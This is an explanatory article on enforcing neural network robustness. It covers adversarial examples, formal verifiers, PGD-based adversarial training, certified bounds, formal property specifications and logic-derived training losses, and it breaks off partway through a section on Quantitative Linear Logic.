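# Enforcing neural network robustness: formal verification, logic-derived losses and certified training

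## What robustness means and two ways to enforce it

A neural network is robust if small changes to its input don't change its decision. Most networks, including very accurate ones, are not robust. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. One approach is to train the network with a penalty for decisions that small changes can flip. This usually makes the network more robust, but it doesn't prove that any decision is safe from such changes. The other approach is to run a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change flips the decision. A verifier can guarantee this, but it is slow and doesn't make the network more robust.

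The two remedies come from fields that long had little to do with each other. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) traces both to Alan Turing, who in 1948 described machines that learn and in 1949 proved that a small program for computing factorials was correct. He could prove this because factorials have a mathematical definition. Nobody can write such a definition for "picture of a cat", so researchers verify narrower properties of neural networks, and they have studied robustness the most.

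### Scores, margins and losses

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It passes a list of numbers (for a photo, the brightness of each pixel) through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results, and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The most common one is the ReLU, max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A classifier is a network that outputs a score for each class it can recognise, and its decision is the class with the highest score.

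The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A positive margin means the decision is correct, and a large positive margin means the scores would have to change a lot before the decision changed.

Here is a classifier small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two ReLUs:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2), h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

Class A gets the score h1 and class B gets the score h2 + 0.6. For an input that belongs to class A, the margin is then

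m = h1 − h2 − 0.6

At the input (1, 1), h1 is 2 and h2 is 0, so the margin is 1.4 and the decision is correct.

Training a real network starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss, a function that turns the network's output on a labelled example into a single number, low for a good output and high for a bad one. With two classes, the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. For the small network at (1, 1), the loss is 0.22. At a margin of zero it would be 0.69, and it keeps rising as the margin becomes more negative.

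Gradient descent then lowers the loss by moving every weight a little in the direction that reduces it, many thousands of times. It finds that direction from the gradient, which lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. Each derivative measures how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Suppose the constant −0.6 in the small network is a weight. The derivative of the loss with respect to it, at (1, 1), is about −0.20, so raising the constant lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.5, the constant becomes −0.50 and the margin rises to 1.5. The same change lowers the margin of every class B example by 0.1, which is one reason each step averages the gradient over a batch of examples.

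### Changes too small to see

An adversarial example is a natural-looking input that someone has altered slightly to produce a wrong output. The standard example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which changed every value in a photo of a panda by 0.007, up or down, the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The image classifier GoogLeNet recognised the panda in the original but labelled the altered photo "gibbon" (caption in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) highlights that the original and altered versions can look identical to the human eye.

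Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such tiny changes matter because they add up across many inputs. Take a layer that multiplies n inputs by weights and sums the results. If each input moves by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by ε times n times the average size of a weight. For an image with 150,528 values and an ε of 0.007, the sum grows by about 1,050 times the average size of a weight, though no single value changes visibly. On images of handwritten digits, with brightness from 0 to 1, they used changes of up to 0.25 to drive a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9 percent, though people can still read the altered digits easily.

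Random noise does much less harm, because the pushes mostly cancel out. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) drew random points close to their test images, and more than 98 percent passed their robustness checks. They rightly call this rate deceptive, because an attacker doesn't choose points at random.

So the definition has to cover every nearby input. A network is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε, if

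for every x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each value, the decision at x′ is the same as the decision at x.

If the network classifies x correctly, this is equivalent to requiring a positive margin at every such x′. The property is called "local" because it covers only the inputs near x. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that a network cannot learn this kind of property from data alone, because the property must also hold for inputs that are not in the data.

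We can check the small network exactly. For the input (1, 1) and a radius of 0.5, x1 and x2 can each lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. Their sum is at least 1, so the first ReLU leaves it unchanged and h1 is always x1 + x2. Whether the second ReLU is active depends on which input is larger.

- If x1 is at most x2, then h2 = 0 and m = x1 + x2 − 0.6. This is smallest at (0.5, 0.5), where it equals 0.4.
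- If x1 is larger than x2, then h2 = x1 − x2 and m = 2·x2 − 0.6. Here x1 has dropped out, and the smallest value comes at x2 = 0.5. It is again 0.4.

The worst margin is therefore 0.4, which occurs at every point on the edge where x2 = 0.5. Because this margin is above zero, the network is robust at (1, 1) with radius 0.5.

This complete proof needed two cases because one ReLU could be active or inactive. Each additional undecided ReLU can double the number of cases. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every network as networks grow.

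### Verifier and loss

A verifier does what the case split above did, for networks with thousands or millions of ReLUs. The systematic version of this splitting is called branch and bound. Given a network with fixed weights, a property and a time limit, the verifier returns one of three answers. "Proved" means the property holds for every allowed input. "Violated" comes with a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. "Unresolved" means the verifier ran out of time or got stuck.

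All three answers are common in practice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182 on the competition's main set of problems. They also describe a harder test, in which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness checks on six image classifiers trained with verification in mind. It left 2,994 checks unresolved.

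A verifier returns "proved" or "violated", while a training loss returns a number. A loss of 0.3 may be better than 0.5, but neither proves that a property holds. Unlike the verifier's answer, the loss has a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the loss.

The two methods have complementary strengths, so practitioners combine them in a loop. They train the network, verify it, and, if too many inputs fail, train it again with the property in mind. Casadio and colleagues call this the continuous verification cycle. Their experiment shows why verification alone is not enough. On accurate networks with ordinary training, verification succeeded for only 0 to 1.5 percent of images, depending on the data and the exact property. They then trained with a penalty on outputs that change quickly as the input changes. For one set of clothing images, this raised the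 share of images around which the verifier could prove correct classification from 1.5 to 34 percent. For traffic signs, the share rose only from 0.5 to 4.5 percent.

Retraining also helps because how hard a network is to verify depends on its particular weights as well as the function they compute. The software behind Relusplitter, a problem set in the 2026 competition, deliberately rewrites a network into an equivalent one on which the same property is harder to prove. A suitable loss can push the weights towards a form that verifiers handle well.

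Cordeiro and colleagues describe training and verification as two parallel pipelines, each with its own version of the property and often its own version of the network. The loss may therefore encode a slightly different property from the one the verifier checks, even for plain robustness, and the mismatch can go unnoticed.

### Training against the worst input

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the examples as they are. To train for robustness, one minimises the average of the worst loss near each example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem, a form that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work around 1940:

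minimise over the weights θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(θ, x′, y) over all x′ within ε of x ]

Here L is the loss and y is the correct class. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss. If it is small enough for an example, no allowed change to that example can flip the decision.

Computing that maximum exactly is as hard as verification, and training would need it millions of times. Mądry and colleagues replaced it with an attack, a search for a bad input within the radius. Their search, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the same derivatives as training, but it keeps the weights fixed and moves the input:

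1. Start at the original input, or at a random point within the radius.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Its sign shows, for each input value, whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss.
3. Move every input value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If a value has ended up more than ε away from where it was in the original input, set it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
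5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. For a more thorough search, start again from other random points and keep the worst result.

On the small network, suppose PGD starts at the random point (1.2, 0.9) with α = 0.25. Since x1 is larger than x2, the margin is 2·x2 − 0.6, which depends only on x2 and starts at 1.2. The first step lowers x2 to 0.65 and the margin to 0.7. The second step would lower x2 to 0.40, which is outside the radius, so the projection moves it back to 0.5. The margin is now 0.4, and further steps don't change it. This is the true worst case, but we know that only from the earlier proof.

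Goodfellow and colleagues made their adversarial panda image by taking a single step of size ε from the original. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01, within a radius of 0.3, for their digit classifiers.

For each batch of training examples, PGD finds a bad version of every input, and then an ordinary gradient descent step improves the weights on those bad versions. In the small network, the derivative with respect to the constant −0.6 is about −0.20 at (1, 1) but −0.40 at the worst input, so a training step on the worst input changes the constant about twice as much. By Danskin's theorem, if the loss is smooth, its gradient with respect to the weights at the true worst input gives a valid direction for lowering the maximum loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because networks with ReLUs aren't smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues still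 found that the loss on attacked inputs fell steadily during training.

The procedure's reliability depends on how well the search finds violations. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This is decent evidence that the search rarely misses much, though they grant that isolated worse points could exist. A more thorough search does find more violations. The same digit classifier was right on 93.2 percent of test images after 40 PGD steps from one start, but on only 89.3 percent after 100 steps with 20 restarts.

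### Three losses in order

An attack can only understate the worst case. Other methods can only overstate it. They compute a guaranteed lower bound on the margin over the whole region within the radius, and then the loss at that bound. (The cheapest of them, interval bound propagation, passes a lower and an upper limit for every value through the network.) For any network, any example and any radius, this gives

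attack loss ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from guaranteed bounds

The left half holds because the attack returns one input from the region, and the loss at that input cannot exceed the maximum over the region. The right half holds because a lower margin means a higher loss, so if no input in the region has a margin below the bound, none has a loss above the loss at the bound. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) state in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* that for this to hold, the loss must depend only on differences between scores and must rise whenever a wrong class gains on the right one, as cross-entropy does.

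In the small network, the true worst-case margin is 0.4, which gives a loss of 0.51. An attack that starts at (1, 1) and stops after one step of 0.25 reaches (0.75, 0.75), where the margin is 0.9 and the loss is 0.34, so the network looks safer than it is. A method that guarantees a margin of at least 0.1 gives an upper bound of 0.64 on the loss. This bound is above the true worst-case loss but below 0.69, the loss at a margin of zero, so it proves robustness. A looser method that guarantees only a margin of at least −0.1 gives a bound of 0.74, which doesn't prove robustness even though the network is robust.

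The gap between accuracy under attack and verified accuracy can be very wide. De Palma and colleagues cite a network that kept 57.7 percent accuracy under attack at a radius of 4/255 on ImageNet, a large image collection. The best verified accuracy at the time was 9.54 percent, on shrunken images and at a quarter of that radius. The two networks differ, so part of the gap may reflect real fragility, and part comes from loose bounds.

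Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, still divide training methods into those that use attacks to approximate the worst-case loss from below, those that use guaranteed bounds to approximate it from above, and newer ones that combine the two.

### Soundness, completeness and coverage

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved really holds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as complete if it reports every true property as proved. As Szász et al. observe, an attack that reports "robust" whenever it finds no violation is complete under this definition, because it never finds a violation where none exists. But the attack isn't sound, so its "robust" is worth little. Completeness is only interesting in a sound verifier, where it means that, given enough time,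 the verifier settles every case with a proof or a counterexample.

Methods that rely on bounds alone are sound but incomplete. When the bounds are too loose, these methods cannot prove a property even though it is true, which *FAME* (2026) calls a "don't know" state. For example, the looser of the two bounds above is −0.1 for a network whose true worst margin is 0.4. Complete verifiers avoid this in theory, but the 2,994 unresolved checks came from one that ran out of time.

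Soundness matters far more than completeness, and the competition's scoring reflects that. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, an unresolved case earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

Coverage is the range of properties, inputs and networks that a method can handle. Training losses have broad coverage because they need only gradients, which ordinary training already uses. Coverage varies among verifiers, and none handles the competition's whole range of problems equally well, from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons to an image classifier with 138 million weights. Each proof also covers only one input, such as a single photo, at one radius.

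For this reason, researchers usually report results as shares of a test set. The attack-tested rate is the share of inputs for which an attack found no violation. The verified rate is the share for which a verifier produced a proof, and it is called certified accuracy when the property is correct classification. Unresolved cases count as failures in the verified rate. One of the six classifiers in the 60,000-check test labelled 83.54 percent of its unaltered test images correctly, had a certified accuracy of 66.04 percent, and left 6.58 percent of its checks unresolved. The true share of images on which it is robust is therefore between 66.04 and 72.62 percent.

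## Writing down the property

Certified accuracy uses one definition of robustness, correct classification within the radius. Researchers also use the word for other properties, and a network can satisfy one of these properties and fail another. Training and verification both start from a stated property, so whoever builds the network has to choose one and write it down exactly.

### Four definitions

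Casadio and colleagues compare four definitions of robustness. In the formulas below, x is a known input, x′ is any other input, and f(x) is the list of scores for x. Bars denote distance, and |x′ − x| is the largest change to any single value. The symbol ⇒ means "implies".

- Classification robustness: for all x′, |x′ − x| ≤ ε ⇒ the correct class has the highest score in f(x′)
- Strong classification robustness: for all x′, |x′ − x| ≤ ε ⇒ p(x′) ≥ η
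- Standard robustness: for all x′, |x′ − x| ≤ ε ⇒ |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ
- Lipschitz robustness: for all x′, |x′ − x| ≤ ε ⇒ |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L · |x′ − x|

p(x′) is the probability of the correct class, which networks usually compute from the scores with a final softmax step. The user picks the constants η, δ and L. Standard robustness limits how far the scores can move. Lipschitz robustness limits how far they can move relative to the change in the input, so a tiny change in the input can cause only a tiny change in the scores. Picking the highest-scoring class has no useful gradient, so DL2, a set of rules for turning formulas into losses, replaces classification robustness with strong classification robustness, which puts a threshold on p(x′).

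The small network from the previous section satisfies all four at (1, 1) with radius 0.5, for suitable constants. At (1, 1), class A scores 2 and class B scores 0.6. Within the radius, A's score stays between 1 and 3 and B's between 0.6 and 1.6. No score moves by more than 1, so standard robustness holds with δ = 1. Each score moves by at most twice the largest input change, so Lipschitz robustness holds with L = 2. A's smallest margin over B is 0.4, which gives A a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)), or 0.60, so strong classification robustness holds with η = 0.52 but fails with η = 0.65.

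Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL, because no allowed input change exceeds ε. In the small network, δ = 0.5 × 2 = 1. The converse fails because the scores may change by the full δ very close to x, where the Lipschitz bound allows only a small change. Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is above 0.5, because the probabilities add up to 1 and every other class must then stay below 0.5. With η = 0.4, the correct class could have a probability of 0.42 while another class has 0.45.

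No definition in one pair implies a definition in the other. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, a network labels an unclear handwritten digit 7 with a probability of 51 percent. If a small change to the image lowers this to 49 percent and the label becomes 9, classification robustness fails, although the output has hardly moved. If a small change raises it to 91 percent, the label stays the same, but standard robustness with a strict limit fails. The definitions agree more often on clear images, where the margin tends to be larger. If no score moves by more than δ, the margin shrinks by at most 2δ, so standard robustness guarantees that the label stays the same wherever the margin at x is above 2δ.

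Classification robustness can also impose contradictory requirements. If two training images with different labels lie less than 2ε apart, the regions around them overlap, and no network can satisfy the definition for both. Casadio and colleagues advise against both classification definitions for this reason. Certified accuracy is still based on one of them, which has the practical advantage that its only constant is ε, and people can judge what ε means. It is much harder to judge what it means for ten class scores to move at most twice as far as the pixels.

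### Training for one definition and checking another

The training experiment by Casadio and colleagues, partly described in the previous section, also shows how the definitions interact. They trained four networks on clothing images and four on traffic signs, each with one hidden layer of 30 ReLUs. One network in each set had ordinary training. Each of the other three had an added penalty for violating one of strong classification, standard or Lipschitz robustness, with PGD searching for violations. The table gives the percentage of 200 test images around which the verifier Marabou proved each property, with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10.

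| Penalty in training | Clothing: classification | Clothing: standard | Signs: classification | Signs: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Strong classification | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard | 2.0 | 65.8 | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| Lipschitz | 34.0 | 100.0 | 4.5 | 97.0 |

None of the eight networks satisfied Lipschitz robustness on any image, not even the two trained with the Lipschitz penalty, but those two did best on everything else. Casadio and colleagues conclude that one should train for the stronger property to verify the weaker one.

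The constants explain part of this result. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, Lipschitz robustness lets a score move by at most 1, while standard robustness with δ = 10 lets it move by 10. The Lipschitz penalty therefore trained the network towards a limit ten times tighter than the one Marabou checked. A standard penalty with δ = 1 might have worked as well, but the experiment did not include that run. The constants also account for the gap between 100 percent and 34 percent on the clothing images, because δ = 10 allows the margin to drop by 20 points, which is enough to flip many decisions.

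The strong classification penalty barely helped, although the property implies classification robustness. That implication depends on the outputs being probabilities, but these networks output scores clipped to between −100 and 100 because Marabou couldn't handle softmax. This may be one reason the penalty did so little.

### Input regions

All four definitions have the form

for all x′: P(x′) ⇒ Q(f(x′))

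where P describes a region of inputs and Q a condition on the outputs. So far, P has always been a cube around a known input, with the same radius in every direction. This suits images, where every value is a brightness on the same scale. It suits other data less well. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalised Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, point out that the cube around the numerical code for a sentence may not contain the code of any other real sentence.

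A more flexible choice is a hyper-rectangle, which has a separate lower and upper limit for each input. In one of the problem sets that Ladner and colleagues describe, the designers reworded each sentence in several ways, turned every version into 30 numbers, and took the smallest hyper-rectangle that contains them all. A hyper-rectangle also doesn't need a data point at its centre, so it can cover, for example, every speed between 100 and 200 and every angle between 0 and 1.

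Some properties relate one input to another, and a hyper-rectangle cannot express those. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, studied a controller for a gliding drone a few centimetres wide, modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. The controller reads six numbers, including the drone's horizontal position x and its height y, and shifts the drone's centre of mass. The drone should glide down the line y = −x. With a threshold of 2 metres, one of the properties is

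y ≥ −x + 2 ⇒ f ≥ 0.187

The property requires the drone to pitch down if it is at least 2 metres above the line. A mirror-image property requires it to pitch up (f ≤ 0.187) if it is at least 2 metres below.

The region y ≥ −x + 2 is a half-space, which is all the points on one side of a flat boundary. In the drone's data, x runs from 0.48 to 41.71 metres and y from −41.68 to 4.20. The region contains both (0.48, 4.20) and (41.71, −39.71). Any hyper-rectangle that contains both positions also contains (0.48, −39.71), which is 41 metres below the line, where the drone must pitch up. Many small boxes could cover most of the half-space, but they would leave gaps along the slanted edge.

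Marabou accepts half-spaces because it handles linear constraints in general, but Kessler and colleagues warn that not every verifier in the annual competition accepts them. The same problem arises in training. Flinkow and colleagues trained a controller for the same drone with an attack that searches hyper-rectangles, so they needed a constant limit on y. They computed it from the x of the training example, which gives y′ ≥ 2 − x. The property as written doesn't limit x′, so for a training example at x = 10 the region includes the position (1, −8), 7 metres below the line, where the loss trains the network to pitch the drone down. A network could do well on this training property and fail the one that Kessler and colleagues verified.

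Boundaries can also be curved. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car whose controller has to satisfy a condition whenever the gap to the car in front exceeds v²/(2B), where v is the closing speed and B is the braking strength. If B is 5 m/s², the limit is 10 metres at a closing speed of 10 m/s and 40 metres at 20 m/s.

### A rule about aircraft

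ACAS Xu is an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its networks are the oldest test problem in the field. The 45 networks take up less than 3 megabytes and replace a 2-gigabyte lookup table. Each network takes as input the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The lowest score marks the best choice, unlike in an image classifier.

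*Reluplex* (2017), named after an early verifier, lists ten properties for these networks. One concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself. In that case "clear of conflict" may not be the best advice, but it should never be the worst, so it must not have the highest score. The input region is a hyper-rectangle:

- distance ≥ 55,947.691 feet
- own speed ≥ 1,145 feet per second
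- intruder speed ≤ 60 feet per second
- both angles anywhere from −π to π

For the output condition, write COC for the score of "clear of conflict", and WL, WR, SL and SR for the other four. COC is the highest if it is at least as large as every other score. To rule this out, at least one other score must be larger:

(COC < WL) or (COC < WR) or (COC < SL) or (COC < SR)

Suppose the scores are 0.2 for COC, 0.3 for SL and 0.1 for the rest. Then COC < SL is true, and one true comparison is enough for the property to hold for that input. If COC ties with SL for the highest score, all four comparisons are false and the property fails.

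Classification robustness joins its comparisons with "and" instead, because the correct class must score higher than every other class. The difference matters for verification because a verifier looks for a counterexample, and negating the property swaps "and" with "or". For the aircraft rule, a counterexample is an input in the region with COC ≥ WL and COC ≥ WR and COC ≥ SL and COC ≥ SR. For an image with ten classes, it is an input in the region where any of the nine wrong classes scores at least as high as the correct one.

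### What each tool accepts

Verifiers read properties in a format called VNN-LIB. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define its new version. The aircraft rule could look like this, without the lines for the inputs' ordinary ranges:

```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input X real [5])
  (declare-output Y real [5]))
(assert (>= X[0] 55947.691))
(assert (>= X[3] 1145.0))
(assert (<= X[4] 60.0))
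(assert (and (>= Y[0] Y[1]) (>= Y[0] Y[2])
             (>= Y[0] Y[3]) (>= Y[0] Y[4])))
```

X[0] is the distance, X[3] and X[4] are the speeds, and Y[0] is COC. The file describes a counterexample to the rule, so the rule holds if the verifier reports that no input fits. The user has to negate the rule by hand, and forgetting to do so reverses the meaning of the answer.

The formats, languages and training methods differ in which properties they accept.

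| | Input region | Condition on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| VNN-LIB 1.0 | Limits on single inputs, joined by "and" and "or" | Comparisons, joined by "and" and "or" |
| VNN-LIB 2.0 | Comparisons between sums and products of inputs | The same, also for values inside the network and for several networks |
| Vehicle | Formulas with "for all", as far as the verifier behind it can solve them | The same |
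| Differentiable logics with PGD | Usually fixed limits on each input | Comparisons, joined by "and" and "or" |
| Certified training | Usually a cube around a training example | Usually correct classification |

Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so different verifiers accepted slightly different files. It also covered only one network with one input list and one output list. People worked around the format's limits by building part of the property into the network. For example, the designers of a power-grid problem in the competition added sines and cosines to their network because the format had none. Cordeiro and colleagues note that stating robustness around a single image takes a couple of thousand lines in this format, though it is one line of mathematics.

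Version 2.0 has a precise grammar and meaning, which Roy and colleagues also wrote out in the proof assistant Agda. It allows the drone's half-space as an input condition, and also the car's curved region once the fraction is multiplied out. A file can also declare two copies of the same network, which a user needs to compare its outputs for two unknown inputs. The word "real" in the example lets the verifier calculate with exact real numbers even though the actual network rounds, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the answer may then be unsound. In the 2026 competition, every problem set in the main track came with a version 2.0 file. The verifiers read most of these files and used version 1.0 for the rest. A verifier that accepts the syntax for a half-space may still have no method for solving the problem.

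Vehicle is a higher-level language in which a user writes "for all", "and", "not" and "if" directly and doesn't need to negate the property by hand. *Vehicle* (2024) explains that the user can also state the property in units such as metres, even though the network usually takes rescaled numbers. The software translates the same text into a loss for training and a query for a verifier, and can pass the verified property to a proof assistant for use in a larger proof. This addresses the mismatch in the drone example. According to Komendantskaya, Vehicle supported only the Marabou verifier and the Agda proof assistant in April 2025. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes how the developers have since added other proof assistants.

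In training, differentiable logics can express a wide range of output conditions, including the aircraft rule, because they translate each comparison and each "or" into arithmetic. The input regions are limited to those that the attack used to find violations can search. Certified training handles fewer properties, since most of its methods compute bounds on the margin of the correct class, and a drone controller has no classes. Flinkow and colleagues leave combining certified training with general properties to future work.

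### What a local guarantee leaves out

A proof of robustness covers a tiny region. Around an image with 784 pixels, a cube of radius 0.1 fills at most 0.2^784 of the space of possible images, or about one part in 10^548. Most of that space is noise that no camera would produce, so a proof doesn't need to cover all of it, but nobody can say exactly which part matters. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that people therefore approximate the realistic inputs by small regions around the examples they have. A new photo usually lies outside all of these regions.

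A global robustness property covers every input at once. It cannot require the predicted class to stay the same around every input, because any network that predicts more than one class has inputs at the boundary between two. *Reluplex* instead limits how much the class scores may differ between any two nearby inputs. Checking this takes two copies of the network, and the method could prove the property only for small networks.

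The radius also covers just one kind of change. Shifting a photo sideways by one pixel can change some values along a sharp black-and-white edge from 0 to 1, far outside any usual radius, though the picture looks the same. Some problem sets in the competition address other changes, within narrow limits. One covers camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre. Another puts a second network in front of the classifier to generate slanted versions of a digit, so the proof holds only for images that network can produce.

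Proving robustness at one radius does not prove it at a larger one. On one of the aircraft networks, Reluplex proved robustness around a test point at radius 0.025 but found a counterexample at 0.05.

Finally, the property itself can be wrong. Reluplex checked the "clear of conflict" rule on 36 networks and found counterexamples for 35. The developers later decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, so the rule was too strict. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so an aircraft that is already turning may get advice to keep turning even when the intruder is far away.

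A rule that is too weak is harder to notice, because verification succeeds. Marabou couldn't handle the input distance in the Lipschitz formula, so Kessler and colleagues used a fixed limit on the change in the drone controller's output. Within a radius ε, Lipschitz robustness implies a limit of L times ε, but they used L divided by ε, which gets looser as the radius shrinks. At their smallest radius, 0.00001, even the strictest setting allowed the output to change by 1. The controller's output normally ranges from 0.181 to 0.193, or from 0 to 1 if rescaled. Every data point passed at that radius for both the normally trained and the robustly trained controller.

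## Turning the property into a loss

A condition on a network's outputs, such as the correct class scoring highest, either holds or fails at a given input. If a wrong class leads the correct one by 3 points, the condition still fails after a small change to the weights, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

The obvious replacement for a single comparison, t ≤ t′, is the violation t − t′, which is positive when t is too large and negative when the comparison holds with a margin. But most properties, such as classification robustness and the aircraft rule, combine several comparisons. A differentiable logic replaces "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic, and the resulting function is a logic loss.

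These rules deal with one input x′ at a time. An attack takes care of the "for all x′" in front of the condition.

### DL2

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, gave one of the first sets of rules designed for neural networks. L(A) stands for the loss of a formula A:

- t ≤ t′ becomes max(t − t′, 0)
- t ≠ t′ becomes a positive constant ξ if the two are equal, and 0 otherwise
- "A and B" becomes L(A) + L(B)
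- "A or B" becomes L(A) · L(B)

Everything else reduces to these four. The formula t = t′ means "t ≤ t′ and t′ ≤ t", which gives the loss |t − t′|, and t < t′ means "t ≤ t′ and t ≠ t′". DL2 doesn't define a loss for "not". Instead, the software moves each "not" inwards until it applies to a single comparison, so "not (A and B)" becomes "not A or not B", and "not (t ≤ t′)" becomes t′ < t.

DL2 losses are never negative, so a sum of them is zero only if every term is zero, which matches "and". A product of them is zero if any factor is zero, which matches "or".

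Fischer and colleagues give an example of the product using an image classifier with 100 classes, which include baby, boy and woman but not "people". They add up the probabilities of all the human classes, call the total q, and require q to be either very small or very large, say q < 0.05 or q > 0.95. At q = 0.3 the two violations are 0.25 and 0.65, so the loss is their product, about 0.16. Lowering q reduces the loss, so training moves q towards the nearer of the two ranges. At exactly q = 0.5 the gradient is zero, and the loss doesn't push q in either direction.

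With longer formulas, the product can have a small slope and depend heavily on the scale of the scores. The aircraft rule requires that "clear of conflict" not have the highest score. Suppose it scores 0.30, strong left scores 0.25 and the other three score 0.10 each. Clear of conflict then exceeds the others by 0.05, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, and the product of these violations is 0.0004. Raising the strong-left score by a little over 0.05 would satisfy the rule, but the slope of the loss in that direction is only 0.008. If every score were ten times larger, the loss would be 10,000 times larger, although the advice would be the same.

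The loss could in principle also include the input region. Fischer and colleagues found that such a loss can be hard to minimise, because input changes and class scores have different scales and the search works on one while neglecting the other. They leave simple regions out of the loss and enforce them with PGD's projection step.

### Fuzzy logics

Logicians were assigning numbers to statements long before anyone trained a neural network. Fuzzy logics, which go back to the work of Jan Łukasiewicz and Kurt Gödel, give each statement a degree of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true). One minus the degree of truth can then serve as a loss. For two statements with truth values a and b, the three best-known logics use these rules:

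| Logic | a and b | a or b |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) |
| Product | a · b | a + b − a · b |

(The Łukasiewicz and product logics also have min and max as a second pair, but the pair in the table is the one that researchers have used for training.)

Suppose both statements are mostly false, with a = b = 0.2. Gödel's "and" gives 0.2, and improving only one statement leaves it at 0.2. Łukasiewicz's gives max(−0.6, 0) = 0 and stays at 0 after a small change in either value, so training gets stuck even though both statements need to improve. Fischer and colleagues use this case to criticize an earlier system built on the same rule. DL2's loss for raising both values to 1 has a slope of −1 for each. The product gives 0.04, with a slope of 0.2 for each statement, which training can use, but the slope shrinks quickly as formulas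 get longer. With nine statements that are each half true, the slope for each is 0.5^8, or about 0.004.

Comparisons are awkward in fuzzy logics because class scores don't lie between 0 and 1. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) rescales the difference between the two scores. For positive numbers with t larger than t′, it gives t ≤ t′ the truth value 1 − (t − t′)/(t + t′), so "3 ≤ 2" is 0.8 true and "103 ≤ 102" is 0.995 true. Adding 100 to every class score doesn't change a classifier's decision, but it makes a violation almost disappear from this loss.

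### A measure from robotics

Signal temporal logic is a language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as "the robot visits both places every four seconds". Engineers score how well a robot's path satisfies such a rule. The score is positive if the rule holds and negative if it fails, the opposite sign from a loss. Traditionally, the score for rules joined by "and" is the minimum of their individual scores.

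Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, objected that a minimum hides progress. If several parts are equally bad, improving one of them doesn't change the minimum, so a learning algorithm gets no credit for it. They call this the shadowing problem. Their replacement is a weighted average that leans heavily towards the worst part. Write r_i for the parts, r_min for the smallest, and d_i = (r_i − r_min)/r_min. Then "and" is

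- the sum of r_i · e^(−ν·d_i), divided by the sum of e^(−ν·d_i), if r_min is positive
- the sum of r_min · e^(d_i) · e^(ν·d_i), divided by the sum of e^(ν·d_i), if r_min is negative
- 0 if r_min is 0

The constant ν controls how closely the result follows the minimum, and it was 3 in the robot simulations. When r_min is negative, an ordinary average could still be positive if one part fails badly and another succeeds by a wide margin. Replacing r_i with r_min · e^(d_i) prevents this by keeping every term negative.

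### Quantitative Linear Logic

The newest of these logics is Quantitative Linear Logic, or QLL. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, return to the sign of a loss, where lower is better, and leave the violation t − t′ as it is, without cutting it off at zero. "Not" changes the sign. For two violations a and b, the other rules are

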